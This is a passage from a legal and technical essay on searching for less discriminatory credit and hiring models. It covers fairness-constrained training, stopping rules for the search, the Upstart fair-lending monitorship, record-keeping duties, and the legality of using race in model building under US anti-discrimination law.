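The weight w sets how much the disparity counts in training. At w = 0, the developer gets an ordinary model. As w rises, the trained model has a smaller disparity but more error. The developer can train models at many weights and plot a curve of the best combinations of error and disparity, which economists call a Pareto frontier. If Model A lies on the frontier, no model of that kind performs equally well with a smaller disparity. Cen and colleagues treat the distance between an existing model and the frontier as a measure of how easily the defendant could have found an alternative.

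Adversarial debiasing is a variant in which a second model predicts an applicant's race or sex from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct. The lending company Upstart describes this as its approach in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. Another variant, distribution matching, makes the spread of scores more similar across groups. Samad and colleagues report that applying it to mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13 percent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 percent, without a loss of accuracy.

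These methods steer the search toward fairer models rather than relying on chance to find one. But they require access to the training process, time for retraining and usually the use of each person's race or sex during training, which many lenders consider legally risky. Most training methods also work only with smooth quantities, while approval rates jump each time a person crosses the cutoff. Developers therefore penalise a smooth approximation of the gap in approval rates. Gillis and colleagues point out that a poor result may then mean either that no fairer model exists or that the approximation misdirected the search.

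### Exact search over simple models

Gillis and colleagues avoid approximation by searching a simple type of model exhaustively. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and approves applicants whose total passes a cutoff. Their method needs the existing model's error rates and a set of records with inputs, outcomes and group membership. It then works as follows:

1. For every person in the records, the program creates a variable that equals 1 if the new model makes a mistake about that person and 0 otherwise.
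2. It adds up the mistakes to get two error rates: the share of repayers whom the model rejects and the share of defaulters whom it approves.
3. It requires both rates to be no higher than the existing model's, apart from any tolerance that the user allows.
4. It looks for the weights that minimise the disparity, setting aside whole families of solutions once it can prove that none of them beats the best one found.

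The program returns the fairest model it found and a lower limit on the disparity of any linear model that meets the conditions. If the model's disparity equals that limit, the model is proven optimal. The method can therefore rule out an LDA as well as find one, whereas random retraining can only find one. The method can rule out only linear models with the same inputs, target and records, so a lender could not use it to show that no alternative of any kind exists.

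The researchers ran 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of existing model and three economic scenarios. They measured disparity as the difference between groups in the share of repayers rejected, not as the selection-rate gap. They compared men and women in two datasets, and people with short and long credit files in the third, which came from the credit-scoring company FICO. Some lenders use the length of a credit file as a stand-in for protected traits. The program proved its answer optimal in 14 audits and reached the one-hour time limit in the other four.

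The table shows the audits of logistic regression models in the standard scenario. Arrows run from the existing model to the alternative.

| Dataset | Disparity on the records searched | Disparity on new records | Repayers rejected, new records | Defaulters approved, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German Credit | 12.3 → 0 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
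| Adult (incomes) | 0.9 → 0 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

In the Adult rows, "repayers" are people who earn more than $50,000, since that dataset has no loans.

On new records, disparity fell in 15 of the 18 audits. Gillis and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains generalise, but their published error rates support a more cautious conclusion. The alternative kept both error rates at or below the existing model's in only two audits, both on the Adult dataset, where disparity fell by about 0.4 and 1.1 points. In the German Credit example, the alternative approved almost twice the share of defaulters that the existing model did, so few lenders would accept it as equally effective. The program had searched only about 200 German records and chose weights that fit them too closely.

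The FICO result is more encouraging because the disparity fell by about 8 points on new records, while each error rate rose by only about 1 point. Whether that qualifies as an LDA depends on ε.

### Limits on accuracy and computation

A defendant might argue that no fairer model could have been as accurate. Laufer and colleagues worked out when that is true. They assume in their proof that the firm knows exactly who is qualified and can use lotteries.

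In the paper's example of 50 people, group 1 has 35 members, 15 of them qualified, and group 2 has 15 members, 5 of them qualified. A perfectly accurate rule would select 42.9 percent of group 1 and 33.3 percent of group 2, a gap of 9.5 points. Such a rule therefore always produces a gap when the groups' base rates (their shares of qualified people) differ.

The firm can close the gap by rejecting some qualified members of group 1 or selecting some unqualified members of group 2. Whichever costs less determines the highest utility that a rule with no gap can reach:

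U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified people, BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates, and λ is the weight on wrongly selecting someone. With λ = 1, selecting unqualified members of group 2 is the option that loses less utility, and U* is 1 − 0.5 × 0.095, or about 0.95. For any rule with a utility of 0.95 or less, another rule exists that has no gap and at least as much utility. Above that threshold, the gap can often still shrink, but not to zero.

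Few real models come near the threshold. Suppose 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants to the owner of Model A would repay. With λ = 1, U* would be about 0.91, while Model A's utility would be 0.37. The owner therefore could not defend the 18-point gap as mathematically inevitable. The theorem wouldn't help a plaintiff much either, because the better rule depends on already knowing who will repay, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could train a model to identify those people.

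A defendant might also argue that finding the best model would take too much computing. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any LDA exists is NP-complete, even with full information about the population. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and the time required can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The proof uses the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to zero. Similarly, selecting each type of applicant raises or lowers the gap between groups, and the firm needs a combination whose effects cancel out without losing utility.

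Laufer and colleagues propose ignoring trivial improvements. If a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) has to reduce the gap by at least some small proportion, the firm needs only a model close to the least discriminatory one, and their method finds one in a manageable time. This again assumes full information, which no developer has. Although the search is computationally hard in the worst case, Gillis and colleagues solved most of their cases within an hour.

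### Performance on new applicants

The limit that matters most for litigation is that a developer must choose a model before seeing the people it will score, whereas a plaintiff can search for an alternative after the results are in. Laufer and colleagues show how easily this hindsight can mislead. If no two applicants are identical, an expert can write a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid and everyone who applied after deployment. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and produces no gap in approval rates between groups on the new ones, but no lender could use it. A court could exclude such an obvious trick, but complex models can memorise their training records in much the same way, and no clear line separates the trick from an ordinary model that fits its data too closely.

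Laufer and colleagues therefore define an LDA by its projected performance. A court should ask whether one could reasonably expect the candidate model to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. If both models are of the same type, their results on representative data are a fair guide to their future performance. If the plaintiff offers a complex neural network to replace a simple regression, the court should be more suspicious, because the network is more likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data.

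They also distinguish between blame and reform. Suppose that two models look equally good before deployment and the developer picks one at random. A year later, the other turns out to have a smaller gap. A court should use only the records available before deployment to decide whether the developer did wrong, but it has reason to use all the records to decide which model the developer should use from now on. A plaintiff could still argue that the original records were unrepresentative, for instance because they came from another country.

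Their proposal assumes that a court has no fresh records on which to compare the models. Fagan's proposed contest between models would supply some. Where possible, a contest gives a more direct answer than any rule about complexity, but it would still lack outcomes for people the lender rejected.

### When a smaller gap leaves borrowers worse off

An earlier version of the same paper, *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), shows that judging an LDA only by the gap and the firm's interests can miss harm to consumers. Default harms borrowers as well as lenders, and the two may weigh that harm differently. The paper proves that an alternative can narrow the gap and serve the firm at least as well, but leave consumers worse off, possibly including members of the disadvantaged group.

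Suppose an alternative raises the share of repayers approved from 70 to 80 percent and the share of defaulters approved from 20 to 28 percent. For a lender with λ = 1, utility rises by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. If borrowers suffer twice as much from a wrongful approval, so that λ = 2, their utility falls by 0.06. The version of Model B with 80 Black defaulters might have this effect because, compared with Model A, 92 more Black borrowers would get loans and repay them, but 28 more would default and damage their credit.

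The proposed remedy is to require the alternative to pass the utility test for consumers as well as for the firm. Developers can apply the test without knowing the exact value of λ, the weight borrowers give a default relative to a loan they can repay. Utility is linear in λ, so an alternative that is an improvement at both ends of a plausible range is an improvement everywhere between them. A developer who thinks the right weight lies between 1 and 3 can test both values and reject any model that fails at either. This adds little computation to the search.

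## How much searching is enough and what record shows it

A developer can always train another model, and it might have a smaller gap than any before it. Critics of a duty to search have emphasized this. Hays and colleagues quote a 2022 complaint on a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed".

In *Grutter*, the Supreme Court required serious, good-faith consideration of workable alternatives but not the exhaustion of every conceivable one. The same principle makes sense for models but is harder to apply. A law school can name its alternatives, such as a lottery or a percentage plan, and give a reason for rejecting each, but a developer can't list the models it has not trained. It has to judge from the ones it has trained whether training more would help.

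A fixed number of searches would be a poor substitute for that judgement. Black and colleagues cite FairPlay, a vendor that works with lenders, which found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some that were both accurate and fairer when it ran 300. They would base the extent of the search on what a firm can reasonably spend. In their view, a firm should make any improvement that pays for itself, follow practices that independent research has shown to work, and spend more when the disparity is larger. If it built a model without considering disparate impact, it could not use the money already spent on that model as an excuse. These principles help a firm set a budget, but they don't identify the point at which more searching stops being worthwhile.

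### A rule for stopping

Hays and colleagues treat each new model as a purchase. It costs money to train, and it may or may not beat the smallest gap found so far. The developer should continue while the expected improvement is worth more than the price. If c is the cost of one more model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit, the developer should stop when

expected reduction from one more model ≤ γ, where γ = c / b

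Suppose the owner of Model A pays $500 for each retraining and values a one-point reduction in the selection-rate gap at $10,000. Then γ is 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 points, or 0.0005 on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1.

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. If the next model has a 10 percent chance of a 1.5-point improvement, the expected reduction is 0.15 points and the owner should train it, but if the chance is 2 percent, the expected reduction is 0.03 points and the owner should stop.

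The owner knows neither number, so Hays and colleagues replace both with cautious upper limits. If every model comes from the same random procedure, each is equally likely to be the best. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat them all is therefore 1 in t + 1 on average. But the first t may have been unlucky, which would leave more room for improvement than the average suggests. To allow for this, the developer picks a tolerable risk of error, α, and for t greater than 1 uses the limit

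p = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With α at 5 percent, p is about 11 percent after 60 models and 1 percent after 985. The limit holds for all t simultaneously, so a compliance team can check the results after each model and stop whenever it likes. Doing so would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

The simplest limit on the size of an improvement is the best gap so far, since a gap can't shrink below zero. The developer multiplies the two limits and stops when the product falls below γ. If the best gap so far is 5 points, the owner of Model A can stop after 985 models, because 1 percent of 5 points is 0.05 points. The developer can then certify to a court or regulator, with 95 percent confidence, that one more retraining was not worth its cost.

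### What the certificate costs

The answer depends heavily on b, the value of a smaller gap. Disparate impact law does not supply a figure for b, and Hays and colleagues take it as given. The table changes only the value of a point and keeps the $500 cost, the 5-point best gap and the 5 percent risk of error.

| Value of a one-point reduction | γ | Models needed | Cost of training them |
|---|---|---|---|
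| $1,000 | 0.5 points | 70 | $35,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.05 points | 985 | $492,500 |
| $100,000 | 0.005 points | about 12,400 | about $6.2 million |

A lender that cares little about the disparity can thus certify its search after training 70 models, while one that cares a lot must train thousands. A court that accepted the certificate without questioning b would reward lenders for caring less about the disparity.

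In the middle row, closing the remaining 5 points entirely would be worth $50,000 to this owner, but the certificate costs almost ten times that. Whenever γ is small compared with the gap, the certificate costs roughly the value of the remaining gap multiplied by the natural logarithm of t/α, which is about 9.9 here. Cheaper retraining doesn't help much, because it lowers γ and so raises the number of models required.

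Under stronger assumptions, the owner needs to train fewer models. If models become rarer as they get fairer, or at least no more common, the average improvement is at most half the best gap, and 452 models are enough. If the owner also knew that no model of this kind could have a gap below 4 points, the largest possible improvement would be 1 point, and 158 models would be enough. But the owner would have to defend these assumptions, and the second comes close to assuming the answer. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the average improvement from the models already trained. On their data, this gave slightly worse limits than making no assumption.

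Their experiments suggest that a search stops being useful well before their rule can certify that it should end. Because they had trained thousands of models for each dataset, they could calculate the true expected gain from each additional model. That gain had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer than 10. Their rule generally stopped tens of models too late. It did worse with logistic regression, and with every type of model on the mortgage data.

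Sixty retrainings would cost the owner of Model A $30,000. If the best gap were then 5 points, the certified limit on the next gain would still be nearly 0.6 points, more than ten times γ. A court has to choose whether to accept a search that was probably long enough or require one that the developer can prove was long enough. *Grutter* points toward the first, since good-faith consideration is a lower standard than proof. But 60 retrainings is not a safe harbour, since a large lender's models may behave differently from ones trained on small public datasets.

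A court can also use the rule to infer how much a developer thought a smaller gap was worth. Suppose the developer stopped after trying 70 models, the best of which had a gap of 5 points. The limit on the next gain is then just under 0.5 points, so the certificate holds only if a point is worth about $1,000 or less. A developer that had told regulators it valued a point at $10,000 would need another reason for stopping.

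### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee assumes that the developer fixed the training procedure in advance and drew each model independently. A developer who looks at 50 models, notices that one input widens the gap and removes that input has started a new procedure, so the count restarts. This is awkward because competent engineers learn from earlier attempts as they search.

The rule also assumes that every model in the count is good enough to deploy. The developer can discard models that fail an accuracy threshold but still has to pay for training them. If half of the owner's retrainings fail, each usable model costs $1,000 and γ doubles to 0.1 points.

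Because of chance in the test data, the model with the smallest measured gap usually has a true gap larger than the measured one. The proof also assumes that this difference does not shrink, on average, as the search continues. Hays and colleagues give reasons to expect this in ordinary cases, but the assumption could fail if the models with the very smallest measured gaps had large true gaps.

The most serious limitation is that the certificate covers only the procedure the developer chose. Black and colleagues describe research on models that predict which US taxpayers have broken the rules. When researchers changed the target from whether someone had underreported to how much money was missing, the recommended audits shifted from lower-income and Black taxpayers towards higher-income and white ones. Retraining the original model with new random seeds would not have tested that change.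 A lender might similarly compare models that define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment.

A developer can make the certificate cover some of these choices by having the procedure pick at random among model types, settings or inputs. The comparison of model types that Samad and colleagues recommend as a minimum search could be randomized this way. Collecting new data or rethinking the target is harder to randomize. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding where to direct effort than for deciding when to stop searching. If the next retraining is worth only 0.05 points, the developer should try something else. Hays and colleagues add that a regulator could fault a firm for training a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly as much, because it could have put the effort elsewhere.

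### What an outsider can check

A plaintiff who doubts the developer's account needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's choices. The method that Cen and colleagues propose, which extrapolates from small models to a large one, could provide some. It works in four steps:

1. The plaintiff trains small models with different fairness penalties and plots each one's prediction error against its gap between groups.
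2. She draws the lower edge of the points, which approximates the Pareto frontier for models of that size.
3. She fits a formula with seven constants to this edge, preferably using models of several sizes.
4. She puts the size of the defendant's model and of its training dataset into the formula, which gives the estimated edge for models like the defendant's.

The extrapolation is possible because the sizes of the model and the dataset affect only one term of the formula. That term shrinks as they grow, which moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. The plaintiff can then read from the curve how small the gap could have been at the defendant's own level of error. If the contested model has a gap of 18 points and the curve reaches the same error at a gap of 10 points, about 8 points were avoidable.

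Cen and colleagues think a plaintiff using the method would need less information than plaintiffs have requested in past cases, and the defendant would not have to reveal the model. The method could also help a developer judge, before paying for a large training run, whether a fairer model is likely to exist.

Cen and colleagues call the method conservative, partly because a plaintiff's small models will rarely be the best possible. That is true of the points the plaintiff plots, but less clearly of the curve. Several sets of constants fitted the experimental data well, and the researchers suggest that a user might prefer a curve that lies entirely below the points, which would make the defendant's model look worse. Seven models are also a bare minimum. In their own experiments on 10,000 artificial records, the researchers trained three models for each of 100 penalty weights.

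The formula also measures the gap in average scores, whereas a lender's selection-rate gap depends on who passes its cutoff, so two groups can have similar average scores and quite different approval rates. Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would accept the estimate as proof that an alternative exists. They suggest it could at least support a request for more data or for access to the model, which is the better use for it on the present evidence.

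### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's lending platform uses a model to price and approve loans for banks and investors, drawing on information that includes borrowers' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report arguing that lenders' use of such data could penalise people who attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let an outside law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model. Under the agreement, the firm was to look for alternatives that would "maintain the Model's predictiveness" (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

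The monitor, Relman Colfax, worked with statisticians and issued four public reports. It treated a disparity as large enough to require a search for alternatives if it was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. The disparity in approval rates for Black applicants met both conditions. In its second report, Relman Colfax stressed that this did not by itself show a violation, only that a search was required.

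The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. The monitor used an optimisation program to try many combinations of the model's existing inputs, without adding new data, and tuned the settings that govern training. The monitor would recommend a candidate model only if it performed about as well as the existing one and did not create a significant disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing disparity, or predict meaningfully less accurately for some groups than for others.

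Most candidate models were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity enough. The monitor focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured accuracy with Upstart's confidential error score, which covers both default and early repayment. A lower score is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
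| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the impact ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more under either model, because it collects a fee for each accepted loan. But its partners would have borne the expected losses, and might then have taken their money elsewhere.

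The profit figures are uncertain because the monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were correct. The monitor had evidence against this assumption, since the existing model and both candidates predicted too many defaults. Selective labels were a further problem because nobody could count the good borrowers whom Upstart had turned away.

### Whether Model 2 was good enough

The monitor concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative. Upstart disagreed with the method behind that conclusion, and the parties never resolved the dispute.

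Both sides began with cross-validation. In this method, engineers divide the records into equal parts, called folds, train the model on all but one and test it on the one left out, repeating this until they have tested on every fold. A model's error score varies from fold to fold. From five folds, the monitor estimated that the average score for Upstart's existing model had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it deployed the model, so an alternative whose average was no more than 10 points worse would serve the same purpose. Model 2 was within this limit, but Model 4 was not.

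Upstart compared the two models directly on the same folds, at least 15 times, to see whether one was consistently better. The two methods can produce opposite results. Black and colleagues illustrate the monitor's calculations with five invented error scores: 1000, 1010, 980, 1012 and 1018. The average is 1004 and the standard error is about 6.7. Suppose an alternative scores 5 points worse on every fold. Its average of 1009 is within the monitor's range, so it passes the monitor's test, but it fails Upstart's because it scores worse every time.

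Upstart's method is the better test of which model is more accurate. The folds vary mostly because some sets of borrowers are harder to predict, and comparing the models on the same borrowers removes that variation. But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter, as the monitor argued. The monitor's range is an imperfect measure of what matters because its width depends on how much testing the firm does, and more testing does not change what a given loss of accuracy costs the firm. The monitor calculated that with 15 folds the standard error would have been about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met. It thought that figure was probably too narrow because the folds overlapped.

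Upstart itself generally required a new model to improve the error score by at least 1 point before it would pay for an update. By that standard, a loss of 4.8 points was not trivial.

The monitor had other evidence in favour of Model 2. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its disadvantage may have been mostly in predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not harm borrowers. The monitor also trained a simplified pair of models on loans from before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on those from early 2019. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove.

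In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, which maintained that the monitor's alternative would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The monitor also disclosed that it had never checked whether its alternative would predict less accurately for some groups, which was one of its own conditions. It still warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, firms will rarely adopt one and testing may become "window-dressing." Upstart offered its own approach, but the monitor did not validate it.

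Even if the parties had agreed on every number, they could still have disagreed about whether banks and investors should give up 3.6 percent of their expected profit. The answer depends on how much cost the law requires a lender to bear, which courts have not decided.

Because of the monitorship, Upstart now looks for alternatives whenever a group's impact ratio is significantly below 0.90. Citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest method, adversarial debiasing, mainly when the ratio is below 0.80. Under those thresholds, Model A, at 0.70, would be searched with the newer method, while Model B, at 0.82, would normally be searched only with the older method.

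The search also came too late to help the applicants it concerned. Almost two years passed between the agreement and the third report, and by then Upstart had replaced the model the monitor was testing. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart repeat the process for future versions. Black and colleagues argue that Upstart would probably have found an alternative faster and more cheaply if it had been required to search while building the model.

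### What a search record should contain

Black and colleagues would require a firm to have processes for obtaining or estimating demographic data, testing for disparate impact, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one, and to document why it stopped searching. The disputes over stopping, outside checks and Upstart's accuracy suggest a more detailed list. The examples in the table are invented.

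| What to record | Example for the owner of Model A |
|---|---|
| The starting point | AUC of 0.780, approval rates of 60 and 42 percent, and how the lender estimated race |
| The standard for an acceptable alternative | AUC of at least 0.772 and a gap at least 2 points smaller |
| The range of the search | Three definitions of default, four types of model, and the reason for not buying new data |
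| Every candidate | Random seeds, settings, data versions, and results on held-out records |
| The reason for stopping | $500 a model, $10,000 a point, who chose those values, and the expected gain from one more model |
| The decision | Who made it, when, and why the closest rivals failed |
| Material for outside checks | Test data, a sample of the training data, and the sizes of the model and dataset |

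The owner should write down the standard before seeing any results. Otherwise it could see that the best alternative has an AUC of 0.771 and then set the minimum at 0.772. Upstart and its monitor did not agree in advance on how much loss of accuracy was tolerable, and they ended up with a candidate model and no agreed way to judge it.

The record needs to include the rejected models as well as the chosen one. An outsider who sees only the chosen model can't tell whether it was the best of 500 or the second of two. With the seeds, settings and data, she can rerun part of the search and check whether the results match. Relman Colfax likewise asked that the monitor be able to repeat and verify Upstart's process.

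The record should also be dated, because a court that judges a developer by what it could have known before deployment, as Laufer and colleagues propose, needs to know what data and results existed then. The owner should also add an entry each time it retrains the model or sees a change in the model's disparate impact, since an earlier search may not be adequate for new applicants.

### How the record can count against its owner

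A thorough record is a developer's best evidence of good faith. If a plaintiff later produces a fairer model, the owner can use the record to show that it searched in reasonable places and had no sign that this model existed. Under the duty that Black and colleagues propose, following the best current practice would protect the owner from liability, but it would still have to adopt the plaintiff's model.

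The same record can also give a plaintiff her evidence. Suppose the owner's search found Model B, which narrows the gap by 7.5 points and costs $88,000 in extra defaults. The owner values each point at $10,000, so the improvement is worth $75,000 to it and it keeps Model A. Its files show that it knew of a model that would have approved 120 more Black applicants and rejected it over a difference of $13,000. It would have adopted Model B if it had valued a point at $12,000. A plaintiff would ask who chose $10,000 and why, and she would no longer have to build an alternative or prove that the owner knew of one. The owner could argue only that Model B did not serve its needs well enough.

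Other files can undermine that argument, as Relman Colfax points out. If monitoring logs show that the owner lets Model A's AUC slip by 2 percent before retraining, the owner can hardly reject Model B over a difference of about 0.1 percent, unless it can show that the dollar cost is what matters. The search record and the logs therefore have to be consistent, even though different teams may write them in a large company.

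Not searching helps the owner only if a court reads "refuses" narrowly, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. The lawyer might instead advise searching without keeping notes, but that is worse on any reading, because employees can testify about what they found, while the owner has no way to show that it searched carefully or had an honest reason for its choice.

The safer course is to set a standard for acceptable alternatives before searching, and then to adopt one that meets it. Under the standard in the table, the owner would have had to adopt Model B or something better, because Model B's AUC of 0.779 and 10.5-point gap both qualify. A plaintiff could still argue that the standard was too strict, but she could not show that the owner had rejected an alternative that met it. An owner who is unwilling to adopt what it finds takes a legal risk by searching, and it can avoid that risk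 by not searching, unless a statute requires the search or the record.

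## When the search for a better model uses race

Searching for a less discriminatory model creates its own legal risk, because people whom another model would have approved may sue. The developer can't remove this risk by keeping race out of the project, because comparing models' racial gaps requires knowing past applicants' race, or at least estimating it from details such as surname and address.

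Race-aware model building, which means using race data at any stage, takes several forms, some much easier to defend than others. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many of these forms do not discriminate against anyone and so need no special justification. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) expect courts to treat most forms as affirmative action. Both articles appeared before the 2023 Harvard decision.

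### Measuring results by race

Measurement is the least risky use of race. A lender can run last year's 10,000 applications through Model A, add each applicant's race and find approval rates of 60 and 42 percent for two racial groups, without changing anyone's loan decision. When plaintiffs objected to the questions about race in the US census, a federal district court rejected the claim because collecting demographic data is different from using a suspect classification. Kim reports that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman makes the same distinction. The data may later lead to policy changes, but Hellman considers these too remote to make the collection suspect.

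This protects the measurement but not what the lender does next. Once the lender knows the two rates, a challenger can cite that knowledge as evidence that the lender made a later choice because of race.

### Choosing between finished models

Suppose the developer trains several hundred models without race data, compares their approval rates by race and picks Model B. Model B doesn't receive a new applicant's race and gives the same score to anyone with the same financial record, so race affects the applicant only through the developer's choice of model.

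Choosing Model B over Model A can help or hurt people of either race. Among white applicants, Model B might reject 400 whom Model A would approve and approve 280 whom Model A would reject, a net loss of 120 approvals. Among Black applicants, it might reject 70 whom Model A would approve and approve 190 whom Model A would reject, a net gain of 120. One of the 400 rejected white applicants could claim disparate treatment, arguing that the developer preferred Model B for its racial results.

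Kim answers that this applicant can't easily show that race cost her the loan, because no single correct model existed before the developer considered race. She cites experiments by Black and Fredrickson in which removing one person from the training data changed other people's results with "surprising frequency". If a different random seed could also have cost the applicant her loan, she had no settled claim to it. Kim also relies on *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool and then hired a woman. A federal appeals court held that the man who didn't get the job had only faced more competition, which the law doesn't recognise as a harm.

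The argument about baselines is weaker for a developer that has kept a thorough record of its search. If the record identifies Model A as the starting point and shows that it performed slightly better, the applicant can argue that the developer would have used it but for race. The recruitment analogy is also imperfect, because advertising a job more widely doesn't change the standard for getting it, while choosing Model B changes who meets the standard. Kim's argument is strongest for a developer with many equally good candidate models and no established preference among them.

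### Penalising disparity during training

A fairness penalty uses past applicants' race during training, but the finished model doesn't use race, so a new applicant gets the same score whatever her race. Some vendors of hiring tools advertise this separation between training and scoring. Kim interprets this as a way to signal that they comply with discrimination law.

A model can treat people differently by race without receiving their race. Suppose living in a certain zip code doesn't help predict repayment, but most of its residents are Black. If the penalty for racial disparity is strong enough, the training program may add points for that zip code, and the model would then in effect be awarding points for race. Keeping race out of the scoring also can't be a complete defence, because a lender that used race data in training to find proxies for Black applicants, and then used those proxies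 to exclude them, would plainly break the law.

Kim considers the law uncertain here. In her view, a model is harder to defend the more it seems designed to produce proportional results for their own sake, and easier to defend if the developer can justify each change on its merits. A developer can justify removing irrelevant high school activities from a hiring model this way, but not choosing a penalty weight of 0.3, even if that weight produces a better model. The developer can partly make up for this by checking which inputs gained or lost influence and whether they predict the outcome.

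### Using race as an input

If race is an input, two people with identical records can get different scores. Developers usually include race to make a model more accurate. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company whose model counts the elective computer science courses that job applicants took. Many minority students avoided those courses because they felt alienated in them, so the count predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for the minority. A model that ignores race gives the count the same weight for everyone and rejects many strong minority candidates, whereas one that includes race can learn a separate weight for each group.

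The usual objection is that race then causes the decision, because changing only the applicant's race may change the result. The Supreme Court described causation in roughly this way in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment case. Kim thinks this is the wrong comparison for a model. She would compare the applicant's result with the result if the designers had not considered race, which is uncertain because they could have built many different models. She adds that separate weights need not favour either race as a whole.

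A developer who defends race as an input by showing that it improves predictions is making an argument that the Supreme Court has already rejected in other settings. Ho and Xiang recall that the Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18 percent of young women. The Court also refused to let a pension plan charge women more, although women in the relevant population lived about five years longer than men. Those cases concerned sex, and courts are usually stricter about race.

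### Setting different cutoffs by race

Model C, another invented example, uses Model A's scores but replaces the single cutoff of 620 with separate cutoffs of 624 for White applicants and 598 for Black applicants. With these cutoffs, 57 percent of each group is approved.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) | 4,560 (57%) |
| Black applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) | 1,140 (57%) |
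| Selection-rate gap | 18 points | 10.5 points | 0 points |
| White share of all approvals | 85.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Does an applicant's own race affect the decision? | No | No | Yes |

A white applicant with a score of 622 would get a loan under Model A but not under Model C, while a Black applicant with a score of 605 would get one only under Model C. The white applicant doesn't need to investigate anyone's motives, because the rule explicitly uses race. All 240 white applicants who lose approval lose it for that reason, and no white applicant gains approval.

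A county that used Model C would face strict scrutiny. Ho and Xiang compare cutoffs like Model C's to the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2003. A private lender that used the model would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on race-based decisions. Kim, who defends much race-aware model building, agrees that cutoffs designed to produce proportional results are probably unlawful.

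### The ban on adjusting test scores

Employers face an additional rule under Title VII, which since 1991 has forbidden them to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race. Congress wanted to end race-norming, the practice of grading candidates of different races by different standards. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) cites a federal appeals court's view that adding ten points to every Black candidate's score would break the rule, as would adjusting scores so that each racial group had the same average.

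Title VII forbids employers to weight test scores differently by race, even for a good reason. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam and a field test. Its data show that the written exam predicts success for white candidates and the field test predicts it for everyone else. The city would like to weight the written exam at 75 percent for white candidates and 25 percent for others. This might be more accurate for everyone, but it would still be illegal. The ban could also apply to hiring models that take race as an input, since they may automatically weight other inputs differently by race.

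It is less clear whether a hiring model is an "employment related test." Kim suggests that a model might not be one if it uses information from a résumé rather than answers to assigned tasks. An employer would take a considerable risk by relying on this distinction, because Model C's cutoffs would still be disparate treatment under the rest of Title VII.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The leading case on changing a selection method because of its racial results began in 2003, when New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates and 37.5 percent of Black and Hispanic candidates passed. On the lieutenant's exam, 58.1 percent of white, 31.6 percent of Black and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates passed. City rules limited each promotion to candidates with the top three scores, so no Black candidate could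 have filled the vacancies. City officials argued for throwing out the results, partly because they feared a disparate impact suit. The civil service board split two to two, so the results did not count. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, sued the city.

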